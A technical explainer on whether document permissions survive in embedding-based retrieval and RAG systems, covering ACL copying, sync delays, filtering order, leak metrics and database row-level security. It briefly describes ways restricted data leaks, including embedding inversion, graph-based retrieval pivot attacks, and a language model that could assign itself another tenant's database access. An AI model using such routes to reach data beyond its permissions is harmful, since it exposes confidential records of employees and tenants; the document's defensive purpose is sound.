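# Access permissions in embedding-based document retrieval

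## How documents become searchable vectors, and where their permissions go

Embedding-based document retrieval searches text by meaning. A program cuts documents into passages, a machine-learning model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts these passages in a language model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, find that nearly every enterprise deployment uses RAG because it ties answers to documents and reaches information newer than the model's training data.

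Access to these documents is usually restricted. For example, only HR staff can open an HR folder because the file system checks an access control list (ACL), which records the principals that may read a document. A principal is a person, group or program that can hold access rights. A RAG system works on copies of the documents. Whether the original restrictions apply to those copies depends on what the builders did with the ACL when they made them, and the technique works even if they did nothing with it.

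### One memo's route to an answer

Suppose an HR memo lists this year's bonus dates and amounts. It is stored on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform, in a folder whose ACL admits only the HR group. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) explains that SharePoint permissions are hierarchical and files can inherit them from above, so the memo may have no ACL of its own. An engineer at the same company asks the internal assistant when bonuses will arrive.

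*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher et al., 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before any user asks a question. An ingestion program, running under an account that can open the folder, reads the memo and splits its text into chunks, the passages that the system will embed and retrieve. According to *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), an account of an industry deployment, short coherent passages match questions more reliably than whole documents do, especially when a long document covers several subjects. Each chunk in that deployment consists of text and metadata. The metadata includes at least the source article and the chunk's position in it, but this minimum does not include a list of permitted readers.

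Next, a model called an encoder turns the text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, gives default lengths of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers for its two current text encoders. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page lists lengths from 128 to 3,072 for text, images, audio and video. Encoders are still changing quickly. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents a family of downloadable models that adds support for images of document pages but leaves the text embeddings unchanged, so operators can keep their existing text indexes. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that an index built without permissions can stay in use when the model changes.

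Indexing ends when the embedding, the chunk's text and the metadata are stored in a vector database, which can return the stored embeddings most similar to a query. At retrieval, the same encoder embeds the engineer's question, and the database returns the k chunks most similar to the question (the "top-k"), where k is a small number such as five or ten. At generation, the assistant's software puts those chunks and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

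If a chunk of the HR memo is among the top-k, the engineer now reads the bonus dates, and perhaps a colleague's bonus, in a fluent paragraph. Kumar (2026) imagines almost exactly this case in *Relevance Is Not Permission*, a practitioner's post about the PostgreSQL database, and points out that nobody would notice because every component worked as intended, so no alert fires.

### What "most similar" means

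The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings A and B it is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where A · B multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, which makes the denominator 1 and leaves only the multiplying and adding.

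This example uses two numbers per embedding instead of 1,536. If the engineer's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a memo chunk has (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Two other chunks compare with the question as follows.

| Chunk | Who may read it | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR memo, bonus dates | HR only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Staff FAQ on pay | Everyone | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
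| Canteen menu | Everyone | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The memo wins, and deserves to, because it holds the best answer. The second column played no part in the calculation.

For a small collection, the database can compare the question with every embedding. Ten thousand chunks at 1,536 numbers each need about 15 million multiplications per question, which is little work for a modern processor. Ten million chunks need about 15 billion. Large systems therefore use a nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds similar embeddings without comparing them all. According to *When More Cores Hurts* (2026), a study of vector databases on supercomputers, the most popular choice is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each embedding to some of its neighbours.

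*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes how a search moves through a layered index. The search starts in a sparse top layer with long-distance links and repeatedly moves to a neighbour closer to the query. When no neighbour is closer, it drops a layer and continues over shorter links. In the bottom layer, it keeps a queue of the best candidates found so far, typically five to ten times the number of results requested (k), and returns the best k. For small groups of embeddings, a plain scan of all of them is faster.

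This shortcut means the search can miss some of the nearest neighbours. Recall is the share of the true k nearest neighbours that a search returns, and operators usually tune for a high average, which can hide queries with low recall. In tests reported in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026), an HNSW index tuned to an average recall of 0.99 still left between 3.3% and 29.2% of test queries below that level, depending on the setting. When someone checks permissions with a trial search, the HR memo may therefore be absent only because the graph search missed it, and a slightly different wording of the question may find it.

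### Why the ACL stays behind

If HR saves the same paragraph in the closed folder and in a notice to all staff, both copies get the same embedding, because the encoder takes only the text as input. No calculation on that embedding can show which copy is restricted. Adding the words "HR only" to the text would change the embedding slightly, but a similarity ranking would still return the chunk to anyone whose question was close enough.

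So the permission has to come from outside the embedding. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) examines designs that apply a different secret transformation to the embeddings under each access policy. Even these designs need somebody to supply the policy before the software can pick the transformation. In ordinary systems, the builder can attach the permission to the chunk as metadata, build it into the layout of the index, or leave it in a separate system and check it there.

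Metadata is the most direct of these. In a customer project that Microsoft describes, each chunk's record held its text, a list of allowed users and a list of allowed groups, and the search compared those lists with the identity of the person asking. The weak point is the step that splits documents into chunks. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Azure AI Search, its cloud search service, that the builder must also copy each document's sensitivity label (a tag such as "confidential") onto every chunk's row. Otherwise the service does not filter the chunks by label, even if the document itself is labelled.

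Layout means putting chunks with different readers into different indexes or partitions, so that an engineer's search never includes the one that holds the HR memo. Darapaneni and colleagues rate this as the strongest isolation among the patterns they compare, though it requires more storage and adds more complexity as the number of boundaries grows.

*RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) gives a small example of checking permissions in a separate system. Each chunk's metadata holds only the identifier of its source document, and a permission database, SpiceDB, records who may view which document. (Maheshwar works for the company behind SpiceDB.) The software can query SpiceDB first and search only the permitted documents (pre-filtering), or search everything and then remove what the user may not read (post-filtering). In the demonstration, a user called Kim asks how many paid holidays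 staff get and receives the answer, 50. Maheshwar then deletes Kim's right to view the holiday document, leaving the embeddings unchanged, and repeats the question. The model replies that the context does not specify any.

A company can also avoid making the copy. *Build AI-powered apps without creating a vector database* (Pucelik, 2026) lists keeping permissions in sync "for the life of the application" among the burdens of running a separate vector database. It promotes a Microsoft service that searches the files where they are stored and returns only the results each user is allowed to see. The operator of the search service then has to solve the permissions problem.

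### A company with 10,000 chunks

Later calculations assume a company that has indexed 10,000 chunks. 1,000 are company-wide, and each of nine departments, including HR and engineering, has another 1,000. An employee may read the company-wide chunks and those of one department, which total 2,000, or 20%. If the nine departments were instead nine customer firms sharing one service, each firm would be a tenant, an organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system.

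Han and colleagues define an index's inflation factor for a role as the number of embeddings in the index divided by the number of those the role may read, rounded up to a whole number. For any of these employees, a single index over everything has an inflation factor of 10,000 / 2,000, or 5. A search of the whole index must therefore consider roughly five times as many candidates to end up with the same number of permitted ones.

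Without permission checks, if similarity had nothing to do with department, eight of every ten results would be chunks the employee may not read, and the chance that a ten-result search returned only permitted chunks would be about one in ten million. These figures are only a rough guide, because engineers mostly ask about engineering and their own department's chunks will tend to rank high. But unfiltered search clearly tends to return unauthorised chunks. On an unfiltered test collection with nine access policies, Nouyep and colleagues found at least one unauthorised result for every query.

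### Three questions inside one

"Do permissions survive?" sounds like a single question. It runs together three, and a system can pass one while failing another.

One question is whether a search returns only chunks that the principal may read, as in the example of the engineer and the HR memo. This is what most people mean by access control in RAG. Companies faced the same problem with keyword search long before embeddings.

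Another question is whether someone who holds the vectors can read the text. A database administrator, a hosting provider or a thief with a backup can get the vectors without running a query. If the chunk's text is stored unencrypted in the same record, they can read it directly. Even if the operator has removed or encrypted the text, the embeddings can still reveal it through embedding inversion, which reconstructs text from its embedding. This works well enough that Darapaneni and colleagues treat anyone who can read the vector store as able to read the documents.

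A system's behaviour can reveal hidden documents even when every result is permitted, which is called a side channel. For example, response times and relevance scores can depend on chunks that the filter removed. An engineer who learns only that a document about closing the Leeds office exists has still learned something important.

Even a perfect filter on the engineer's searches does not protect the stolen backup, and encrypting the backup does not stop a search service from decrypting the memo and returning it to the wrong person. Experiments by Nouyep and colleagues support treating such properties separately. The transformed embeddings they tested kept searches inside the right policy, but an attacker with enough matched pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo the transformation. An observer of the database could still sort the embeddings by policy without any such pairs.

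### Counting leaks

Only the question about search results has a simple pair of measurements, which Nouyep and colleagues define. The query violation rate is the share of queries whose results include at least one unauthorised chunk. The unauthorised chunk rate is the share of all retrieved chunks that the principal may not read.

Suppose the engineer's bonus question returns ten chunks: four company-wide, three from engineering, two from HR and one from finance. The engineer may read only the first seven. The unauthorised chunk rate is 3/10, or 30%, and the query violation rate is 100%, since the only query returned unauthorised chunks. If nine more queries each return ten permitted chunks, the unauthorised chunk rate falls to 3/100, or 3%, and the query violation rate falls to 1/10, or 10%.

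If those three bad chunks had instead turned up in three different queries, the unauthorised chunk rate would still be 3%, but the query violation rate would be 30%. The difference matters when judging the system, because a low chunk rate spread over many queries means that most users see something they should not, and a single chunk is enough to disclose a salary.

Both rates also depend on k, because a longer list of results gives an unauthorised chunk more chances to appear. Figures measured at different values of k are therefore not comparable. Neither rate accounts for how sensitive a chunk is, so the HR memo counts the same as finance's lunch rota. A search that returns nothing gets the best possible score, zero, on both rates, so a tester also needs to measure recall over the chunks each person is allowed to read.

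## Copying permissions onto chunks and keeping them current

In SharePoint, the HR memo may inherit permissions from its folder, the library that holds the folder or the site that holds the library. Many permission entries name groups, which can contain other groups. HR may also have sent somebody a sharing link. To enforce the same access as SharePoint, a search system needs either a copy of the resulting permissions or a way to look them up.

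### What a connector has to collect

Vendors call the ingestion program a connector. According to Microsoft, the SharePoint connector in Azure AI Search gathers user and group identifiers at every level from site to file and uses them to compute an effective ACL for each file. The SharePoint connector in Amazon's comparable service, Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, reads site memberships, library permissions, file permissions that override inherited ones, and security groups, including nested ones, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*.

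Some systems also have deny rules, which block a named person from reading a document even if a group they belong to may read it. If the copied permissions list only permitted readers, that person regains access through the group. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes separate lists for allowed users, denied users, allowed groups and denied groups, and a denial always overrides a permission.

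Sharing links are harder to copy. Azure's SharePoint connector, still in preview, handles links for specific people but ignores links that work for anyone or for everyone in the organisation. It also does not support guest users. These gaps hide documents from people who could open them in SharePoint, which is inconvenient but safe. A riskier gap is that the connector ignores SharePoint's information management policies, so search may return documents that those policies block a reader from seeing.

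The copied permissions must also identify each reader reliably. Microsoft tells builders to store the fixed object IDs from its user directory, because email addresses can change. Amazon's service matches people by email address, and AWS makes the company responsible for noticing if it gives a departed employee's address to a new hire. The service also accepts whatever address the application passes to it without verifying who is asking, and AWS says the filter is "not a security boundary".

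A connector needs broad rights to read every file and its ACL. Microsoft's and Amazon's connectors both need full control over SharePoint sites, or access that an administrator has granted site by site. Google Cloud tells administrators to make sure that the account that ingests the data can access everything. Such an account can open restricted and unrestricted files alike, so its ability to open a file doesn't show who else may read it. Unless the connector also fetches the ACL, anyone who can query the index can find whatever the connector could open.

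A Google forum thread, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, reports that a test user could access the table through Google's workplace search and assistant product without having permission. According to an unofficial reply, the product reads the database through its own service account, so the test user's limited rights had no effect.

### Storing the readers or looking them up

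One way to store the ACL is to flatten it. If Anna belongs to the HR group and that group may read the memo, the software works out in advance that Anna may read it and stores that fact. A search can then filter on a simple list without tracing group memberships. Auth0's permission service, FGA, introduced an index of these precomputed permissions in April 2026.

Darapaneni and colleagues call access attributes stored on chunks brittle, because a policy change affects every chunk. The number of chunks that must be rewritten depends on what the list contains. In the example company with 10,000 chunks, an employee who moves from HR to engineering loses access to 1,000 chunks and gains access to another 1,000. The table shows how many chunk records the software must rewrite after three such changes.

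| Change | Chunks list people | Chunks list groups | Chunks hold only a document ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee moves from HR to engineering | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A new employee joins HR | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| HR opens a folder of 200 chunks to finance | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Microsoft recommends listing groups rather than individual users on each chunk. This removes most of the work of keeping permissions current, but the system then has to look up which groups the person asking belongs to.

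The last column describes a relationship-based lookup, the approach used by SpiceDB and by OpenFGA, an open-source permission database. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* gives an example in which Beth can view the engineering folder, which holds three documents. Carl can view only one of those documents, the roadmap. The database stores these facts once, along with a rule that anyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it. To decide whether Beth can read the API design document, it looks up the document's folder and then checks whether she can view that folder. Deleting Beth's right to the folder removes her access to all three documents without changing any chunks.

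This works less well when someone can read very many documents. OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* describes fetching a person's complete list of readable documents as practical up to about 1,000. For larger numbers, it mostly recommends a local index of flattened permissions, updated by a stream of changes, with a final check on each result. This index is again a copy of the permissions, but a much fresher one than a nightly import.

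When a company keeps its documents in SharePoint or Google Drive, OpenFGA also holds a copy of the permission data, which a synchronisation program supplies. A lookup at query time can therefore miss changes that the program has not yet copied.

FGA advises builders to treat a stored list of readers as sensitive data and to fill it with meaningless identifiers instead of names or email addresses, since the stored values tend to spread into logs and dashboards.

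### From the document to its chunks

In the simple case, every chunk inherits its document's ACL. Azure leaves this step to the builder, as it does with sensitivity labels, and it is easy to get wrong. When an index holds only chunks, the usual settings for copying ACL fields have no effect, and the builder must map the fields onto chunks separately or the reader lists will be empty. Microsoft suggests running an administrator's query after the import to confirm that every chunk has its lists.

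Amazon lets builders turn on ACLs only when they create a data source, so a team that skipped them in a prototype has to recreate the source. In September, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) announced tools that show a document's stored ACL and help an administrator find out why a user cannot see the document.

SharePoint's connector copies one ACL per file, so all of a file's chunks have the same readers. But some databases set permissions on parts of a document. Suppose all staff may read the bonus dates in a memo but only HR may read the amounts, and one chunk contains the last two dates and the first few amounts. Giving that chunk the document's general permission lets all staff read those amounts, while giving it the stricter permission hides the two dates from staff outside HR.

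MarkLogic's *Document Level Security and Indexing* gives one product's rule for conflicts between the permissions on part of a document and those on the whole. The part's permissions take precedence if the roles that may read it are a subset of those that may read the whole document, or if neither set contains the other. A builder can avoid many of these conflicts by splitting the text wherever the permitted readers change, though this may make some chunks awkwardly short.

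### Text drawn from several documents

Many systems also index summaries or descriptions that a language model writes from the documents in advance, and the search can return these like any other chunk. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes two well-known methods. GraphRAG finds the people, projects and other entities in a collection, groups related ones and writes a report on each group. RAPTOR summarises passages, then summarises the summaries, and searches all the levels together.

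Builders have good reasons to want such text. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) describes CorpusMap, a system that creates a page for each person, project or other entity mentioned in at least two documents. AI agents that could use these pages scored 6.4 to 11.7 points higher on overall quality than agents that searched only the raw files, and they read 34% to 57% less text on average. In one of the paper's examples, the page for "Project Atlas" combines an email reporting a delay with a status report that names the project's owner.

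An employee who may read the status report but not the email can still learn about the delay from the page. The page can't inherit its ACL from a single parent, because every page is designed to have at least two sources. It also lists each source's file path, which can itself reveal a secret. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the pages may expose documents to people without permission, and suggest building a separate map for each permission level.

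The usual principle is much older than language models. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) traces it to Denning's lattice model of information flow, in which "data carries restrictions forward", and argues that the same insight is needed to stop an agent from laundering a confidential document through a summarisation tool. For a summary S of documents d₁ to dₙ, the cautious rule is

readers(S) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

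which means that only people who may read every source may read the summary.

Under this rule, only people who belong to both HR and finance can read a summary of the HR memo, a finance forecast and a company-wide notice. In the example company each employee belongs to one department, so nobody can read it. Admitting anyone who may read at least one source would be far worse, because the notice alone would open the summary to the whole company. Copying the ACL of the first document processed would make the leak depend on processing order.

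So the rule is safe, but the company can end up paying for summaries that nobody is allowed to see. Building a separate set for each department avoids that but takes more processing. Each of the nine sets would draw on the 2,000 chunks its department may read, for a total of 18,000 chunks instead of 10,000. Anyone with rights in two departments would need another set or would miss the connections between the two departments' documents.

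The rule is also stricter than necessary for some summaries. A total headcount may be harmless to share even if the staff files behind it are sensitive. But software can't reliably recognise harmless summaries, so it is better to let someone with authority over the sources decide whether to release a summary more widely.

To apply the rule, the system must record which documents went into each text. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) presents a tool that records which source statements contributed to an answer from a graph and how the query combined them. The tool is meant to let users inspect answers, but a permission check needs the same record. CorpusMap labels each key fact with its source document, so a builder could in principle hide single facts from some readers. An overview that blends several facts would still need the stricter rule. If a source later gets a narrower ACL, the summaries that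 draw on it must get one too.

Graphs raise another difficulty because the software keeps retrieving records after the search. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) examines systems in which a search finds a chunk and the software then follows links from the entities in that chunk to related records. A permitted chunk can therefore lead to sensitive records, and Thornton concludes that the system must check permissions again when it passes from the search to the graph.

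GitLab, a software development platform, chose a coarser rule for the first version of its knowledge graph. According to its *Security Architecture*, users need at least the "Reporter" role for a whole group to query any of that group's data. People with access to only one project in the group can't query even that project's data through the graph, but the software has far fewer combinations of readers to handle.

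### How old the copy is

A copied ACL shows the source's permissions as they were when the connector last read them. If the connector runs once a day and HR removes a colleague's access to the memo at a random time, the colleague can still find the memo for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. For any interval T between runs, the average delay is T/2 and the maximum is T, plus the time the run takes.

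The schedule accounts for almost all of this twelve-hour delay. Systems that keep metadata and vectors in separate databases also have a gap between updating one and updating the other, but *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured it at 3.54 milliseconds on average.

The 24-hour limit also holds only if the next run detects the change, and in Azure it may not. Since the May 2026 preview, each successful run picks up permission changes on files that have their own permissions. Earlier previews captured a file's ACL only on first import. Permission changes on a site, library or folder still do not reach the files that inherit from it. The HR memo inherits from its folder, so if HR removes the colleague from the folder's ACL, the colleague can keep access for months despite daily runs. The index is corrected only when an administrator orders a permissions refresh or somebody edits the memo,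 which makes the connector recompute the memo's ACL. This is a serious limitation because many companies manage access by folder.

Google's Gemini Enterprise syncs identities and documents separately. The identity sync records which users belong to which groups and can run at intervals from 30 minutes to 7 days. The entity sync records the documents and can run at intervals from 3 hours to 7 days. In Google Cloud's example, user 1 belongs to group 1, which may read page 1. Both the group membership and the page's ACL must be current for user 1 to get the right access, so frequent identity syncs do not fix an outdated ACL.

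A faster incremental sync runs every 3 hours by default, but it covers only new and updated documents, not identity data or deletions. A file that HR deletes from the source can therefore stay searchable until the next full sync, which may be a week away. The real-time option for SharePoint also doesn't sync identity data, according to Google Cloud's *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store*. If an administrator pauses syncing, that stops permission updates too.

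### Removing what should be gone

Deleting a document means deleting every chunk made from it. Editing a document can also leave old chunks behind. If a new version of the memo fills four chunks where the old one filled six, software that overwrites chunks by number leaves the last two in place, and these may still contain last year's bonuses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all chunks with the document's ID before inserting the new ones. Even then, searches can still return stale entries. *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems* (2025) identifies bugs in which updates to the data do not reach the search index.

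A chunk that no longer appears in search results may still be in storage. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on removing planted documents from vector databases, distinguishes hiding an item from queries, which is immediate, from erasing it from storage, which can happen much later. Backups and exports may keep the item even longer. Restoring an old backup also restores deleted chunks, unless the system has kept a record of deletions and applies it during the restore. The ACLs in the backup may also be out of date, so a restored index needs a full permission sync before anyone searches it.

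### What a live check costs

A system can shorten the delay by checking each result's permissions at the source. Amazon's service first filters with the stored ACLs, then checks the remaining documents against SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive or Confluence. For SharePoint, AWS says a change in someone's access typically takes effect within about two minutes. Documents from Amazon S3 don't get this second check because their permissions come from a file the customer maintains, so there is no live system to query.

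The live check runs only on documents that the stored ACL allows, so it can remove a document that is wrongly allowed but can't restore one that is wrongly filtered out. A reader whose access is revoked loses it in minutes, while a newly admitted reader may have to wait for the next sync. For confidential documents, a delay in granting access is better than a delay in revoking it.

A permission check can take very little time. AuthZed's *Building Agentic RAG with SpiceDB, LangChain & Weaviate* traces a sample question in which SpiceDB checks three documents in one request. The check takes 0.04 seconds of the user's 3.4-second wait, or a little over 1%, while the language model takes 2.8 seconds. This is a vendor's demonstration with few documents and a fast permission database, so checks against a remote service such as SharePoint could well take longer.

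Reliability may be the larger problem, because a live check makes every answer depend on another system. If Amazon's check times out, the service withholds the affected documents, and if its SharePoint certificate expires, every user loses every document from that source. AWS warns that a misconfiguration like this produces no error during retrieval, only fewer results or none. Azure also protects the documents when it cannot evaluate ACLs, but Microsoft says the service returns an error with no results, so users know that something is broken.

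FGA's guide proposes a compromise in which the system uses its copy only while the copy's age is within a limit chosen by the builder, such as 15 seconds or 5 minutes. Past that limit, the system switches to live checks or refuses access. The age is the current time minus the time up to which the copy is known to be complete. The normal delay is a matter of seconds. The system must recalculate the age at every request, because a disconnected copy receives no updates and would otherwise still appear fresh.

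For ordinary search, FGA considers it reasonable to show a document's title for a few extra seconds to a reader whose access was revoked, since a live check will block them if they try to open it. In a RAG system, the model can repeat a chunk's contents in its answer without the reader opening the document, so the last permission check has to happen before the chunk is added to the prompt.

Searching the source directly avoids stale copies. Microsoft recommends this for companies that need SharePoint's full permission model, and Gemini Enterprise offers it as "federation". Google Cloud warns that search quality may be lower without an index, and that the text of each question goes to the outside service, which may link it to the person who asked.

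## Checking permissions before, during or after the search

Once the software has the permissions for each chunk, it must check them at some point between receiving a question and answering it. The engineer who asks about bonuses is allowed to read 2,000 of the company's 10,000 chunks. The timing of the check determines whether the HR memo can reach the language model and affects how many permitted chunks the engineer gets in its place.

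Pre-filtering checks permissions first, so the search ranks only the 2,000 permitted chunks. Thoughtworks' *Role-based contextual isolation in RAG* (2026) describes a common version that uses role labels attached to the chunks.

A system that filters during index traversal checks each chunk's permissions as the search reaches it. The search may pass through a forbidden chunk on its way to others, but it adds only permitted chunks to the results.

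Post-filtering ranks all 10,000 chunks and removes the forbidden ones afterwards. Many accounts use the term for two different designs. Some systems remove forbidden chunks from the top-k before they build the prompt, so the model never reads the HR memo. Others let the model read and use everything the search found, including forbidden text, and then inspect its answer.

| When the check happens | What the search ranks | Can the model read the HR memo? | Typical failure |
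|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The 2,000 permitted chunks | No | Slow search, or missed results on some indexes |
| During index traversal | Permitted chunks that the search reaches | No | The search stops before it has found enough |
| After the search, before the prompt | All 10,000 chunks | No | Few results or none |
| After the answer | All 10,000 chunks | Yes | Forbidden facts in new wording |

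Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the goal of secure retrieval as a set:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the collection, d a document, q the query, u the user, θ a minimum relevance and P the access policy. The order of the two tests doesn't change this set. But order matters in most searches, because they return a fixed number of chunks instead of everything above a threshold, and a forbidden chunk in the top ten takes a place that a permitted chunk could have had. If the search is exact, post-filtering returns only chunks that pre-filtering would also have returned, but it can return fewer of them.

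### How many results go missing

If permission is unrelated to relevance, each chunk in the engineer's top ten has a 20% chance of being readable, so post-filtering leaves two on average. The chance that it leaves none is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

To get ten readable chunks on average, the software must fetch 50, ten times the inflation factor of 5. About 44% of queries will still get fewer than ten. To get at least ten in 95% of queries, the software would have to fetch about 75.

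Software that checks permissions after the search removes the chunks that the person may not read. If p is the share of highly ranked chunks that the person may read, a search for k chunks leaves kp on average, and the probability that it leaves none is (1 − p)^k. The software must fetch k/p chunks to have k left on average. The table shows the results for k = 10.

| Share the person may read (p) | Average left out of ten | Queries left with none | Chunks to fetch to expect ten |
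|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | Almost never | 11 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |

How much post-filtering removes depends on the share of chunks the user may read among those closest to the question, which can differ greatly from the share in the whole index. When the engineer asks about a build server, most of the closest chunks come from engineering, and post-filtering removes little. A question about bonuses is closest to HR's chunks. If 60 of those rank above everything the engineer may read, fetching 50 chunks and then filtering them leaves nothing. The staff FAQ on pay, which is open to everyone and might answer the question in general terms, is at rank 61, but pre-filtering would have ranked it first.

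So post-filtering does worst when people ask about something outside their own department. A test set made mostly of engineers' questions about engineering would hardly show the problem.

The software can keep fetching in batches until it has ten chunks the user is permitted to read. This finds the staff FAQ, but only after checking 60 HR chunks. For a contractor who may read only 20 of the company's chunks, p is 0.2%, and the software would have to fetch about 5,000 chunks to expect ten permitted ones.

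An empty result is easy to notice, but when only two of ten chunks pass the permission check, the answer can look complete and still leave out most of what the person was entitled to know. Kumar finds that teams often blame the model or the embeddings for such incomplete answers. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that work with evidence limited by permissions. It uses synthetic documents and scoring that needs no human judges. An assistant could warn users that it has left something out, but the warning would reveal that hidden documents exist.

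### Why filtering first can also lose results

Pre-filtering is easy when the permitted set is small, because the software can compare the question with all 2,000 permitted embeddings and miss nothing. If the company had ten million chunks and the engineer could read two million, the builder would want a nearest-neighbour index.

A graph index such as HNSW links embeddings without regard to who may read them. Suppose each embedding links to 16 others, and an engineer may read 20% of the chunks, spread evenly through the index. On average, about three of each embedding's links lead to chunks the engineer may read. If the search ignores forbidden chunks entirely, around 3% of chunks have no usable link (0.8^16). For someone who may read 1% of the index, around 85% of chunks have no usable link (0.99^16). The search can then get stuck among a few permitted chunks and never reach better ones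 elsewhere in the graph.

Letting the search pass through forbidden chunks preserves those routes but wastes effort. If a user can access 1% of the chunks and these are spread evenly, the search visits about a hundred chunks for each one it may return. Real permissions are less evenly spread, since one department's documents tend to resemble and link to each other. This helps when an engineer asks an engineering question, but does little when the question is about bonuses. Specialised indexes reduce the problem by arranging the graph around roles.

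A query that looks like pre-filtering can also run as post-filtering. Kumar describes this in pgvector, the extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. By default, pgvector scans its approximate index once to collect candidates, then applies the filters. A request for ten chunks can therefore return one or none, without any error message.

Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can continue the scan until enough rows pass the filter or it reaches a limit, by default 20,000 rows visited. That limit is more than the example company's entire index, but only 0.2% of an index of ten million chunks. In the larger index, a search could still return too few results if nearly all the chunks closest to the question belong to another department.

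### Putting the rule in the database

With row-level security, PostgreSQL can attach a permission rule to a table and apply it to every query on that table. Kumar prefers this to filters in application code or in the query itself, because a new agent, a notebook or a debugging script can omit those filters. Row-level security still limits the results to permitted rows if a programmer forgets the filter.

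The protection has gaps that a builder needs to close. A database superuser always bypasses the rule, and so does the table's owner unless the operator prevents it, so the assistant should connect as neither. In Kumar's design, trusted software supplies the user's tenant and roles with each request, and a request without them returns no rows. But any session can change those values. If the language model can send its own database commands, it can assign itself another tenant, so Kumar recommends limiting it to a fixed search function.

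The idea of checking permissions inside the database is stronger than the published evidence for it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, concludes that late access checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites two experiments in which row-level security or filtering inside the database stopped all leaks between tenants.

*Beyond Similarity Search* compares two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. Over 1,000 queries, the design that filtered in application code leaked in two (0.2%), and the one that filtered in PostgreSQL leaked in none. The simulation deliberately included bugs in the application's filter, so the 0.2% reflects the number of bugs assumed. The filter printed in the paper is also an ordinary query condition, which a programmer can leave out, rather than a row-level security rule attached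 to the table.

The speed results are more useful. With filters for tenant and category, the median query took 0.46 milliseconds in the single database, compared with 1.77 milliseconds when the application had to combine results from separate tables. The unfiltered search took 0.91 milliseconds, so filtering made it faster. However, the paper does not report recall, and it used pgvector 0.6.0, which lacks the option to continue scanning when too few results pass the filter, so some of those fast queries may have returned fewer chunks than requested.

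Arceo and Narsing test a different arrangement in their framework, OGX, which first compares the user's attributes, such as team and project, with those of the document store. If they don't match, the request fails before any search or model call. OGX also filters the individual chunks, inside the database where the database supports it and otherwise after the search. Without these checks, 98–100% of test queries returned another tenant's data, and with them none did. (Liu and colleagues report 80% for the unprotected system.) The test queries were designed to find other tenants' data, so these rates are little evidence of how often ordinary questions would leak it.

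When the database can't filter during the search, Arceo and Narsing expect filtering afterwards to prevent leaks but lose more results as the collection grows, which matches the arithmetic above. They recommend pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus for production and say that filtering inside the database keeps recall perfect at any collection size. Kumar's account of pgvector's default behaviour contradicts this. Builders should therefore measure recall for users who can access few documents, even when the database does the filtering.

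### What the 86.1% figure counts

In *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), Namboothiri argues that a system should settle permissions before it defines the set of chunks to search. According to Liu and colleagues, the common retrieve-then-filter design, which checks permissions after the search, "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries" in this study. That figure counts queries that exposed unauthorized context, so it doesn't show that 86.1% of answers gave away secrets.

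The survey's appendix describes the number differently, as a "structural leak rate" that counts unauthorised chunks the search retrieved. It separately lists rates of 41.3% and 29.5% for leaks in the answers, which were detected by matching keywords. It also lists a violation rate of 100%. All of these rates fell to zero when authorisation came first.

It is unclear from the survey's two descriptions whether 86.1% is a share of queries or of chunks. The 100% violation rate suggests chunks, because the share of queries with unauthorised results should also have been 100%. If it is a share of chunks, 86.1% is close to the figure that simple arithmetic gives for the example company, where about 80% of the chunks returned by an unfiltered search are unauthorised and nearly every query returns at least one.

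The structural leak rate is measured on retrieved chunks, so it can't show whether a filter before the prompt works. Such a filter removes chunks after the search has retrieved them, so the rate would stay at 86.1% even if the model never read any forbidden text. The answer leaks are more worrying because, unless the keywords matched by chance or the model already knew the facts, the model must have read some forbidden chunks, which a working filter would have prevented.

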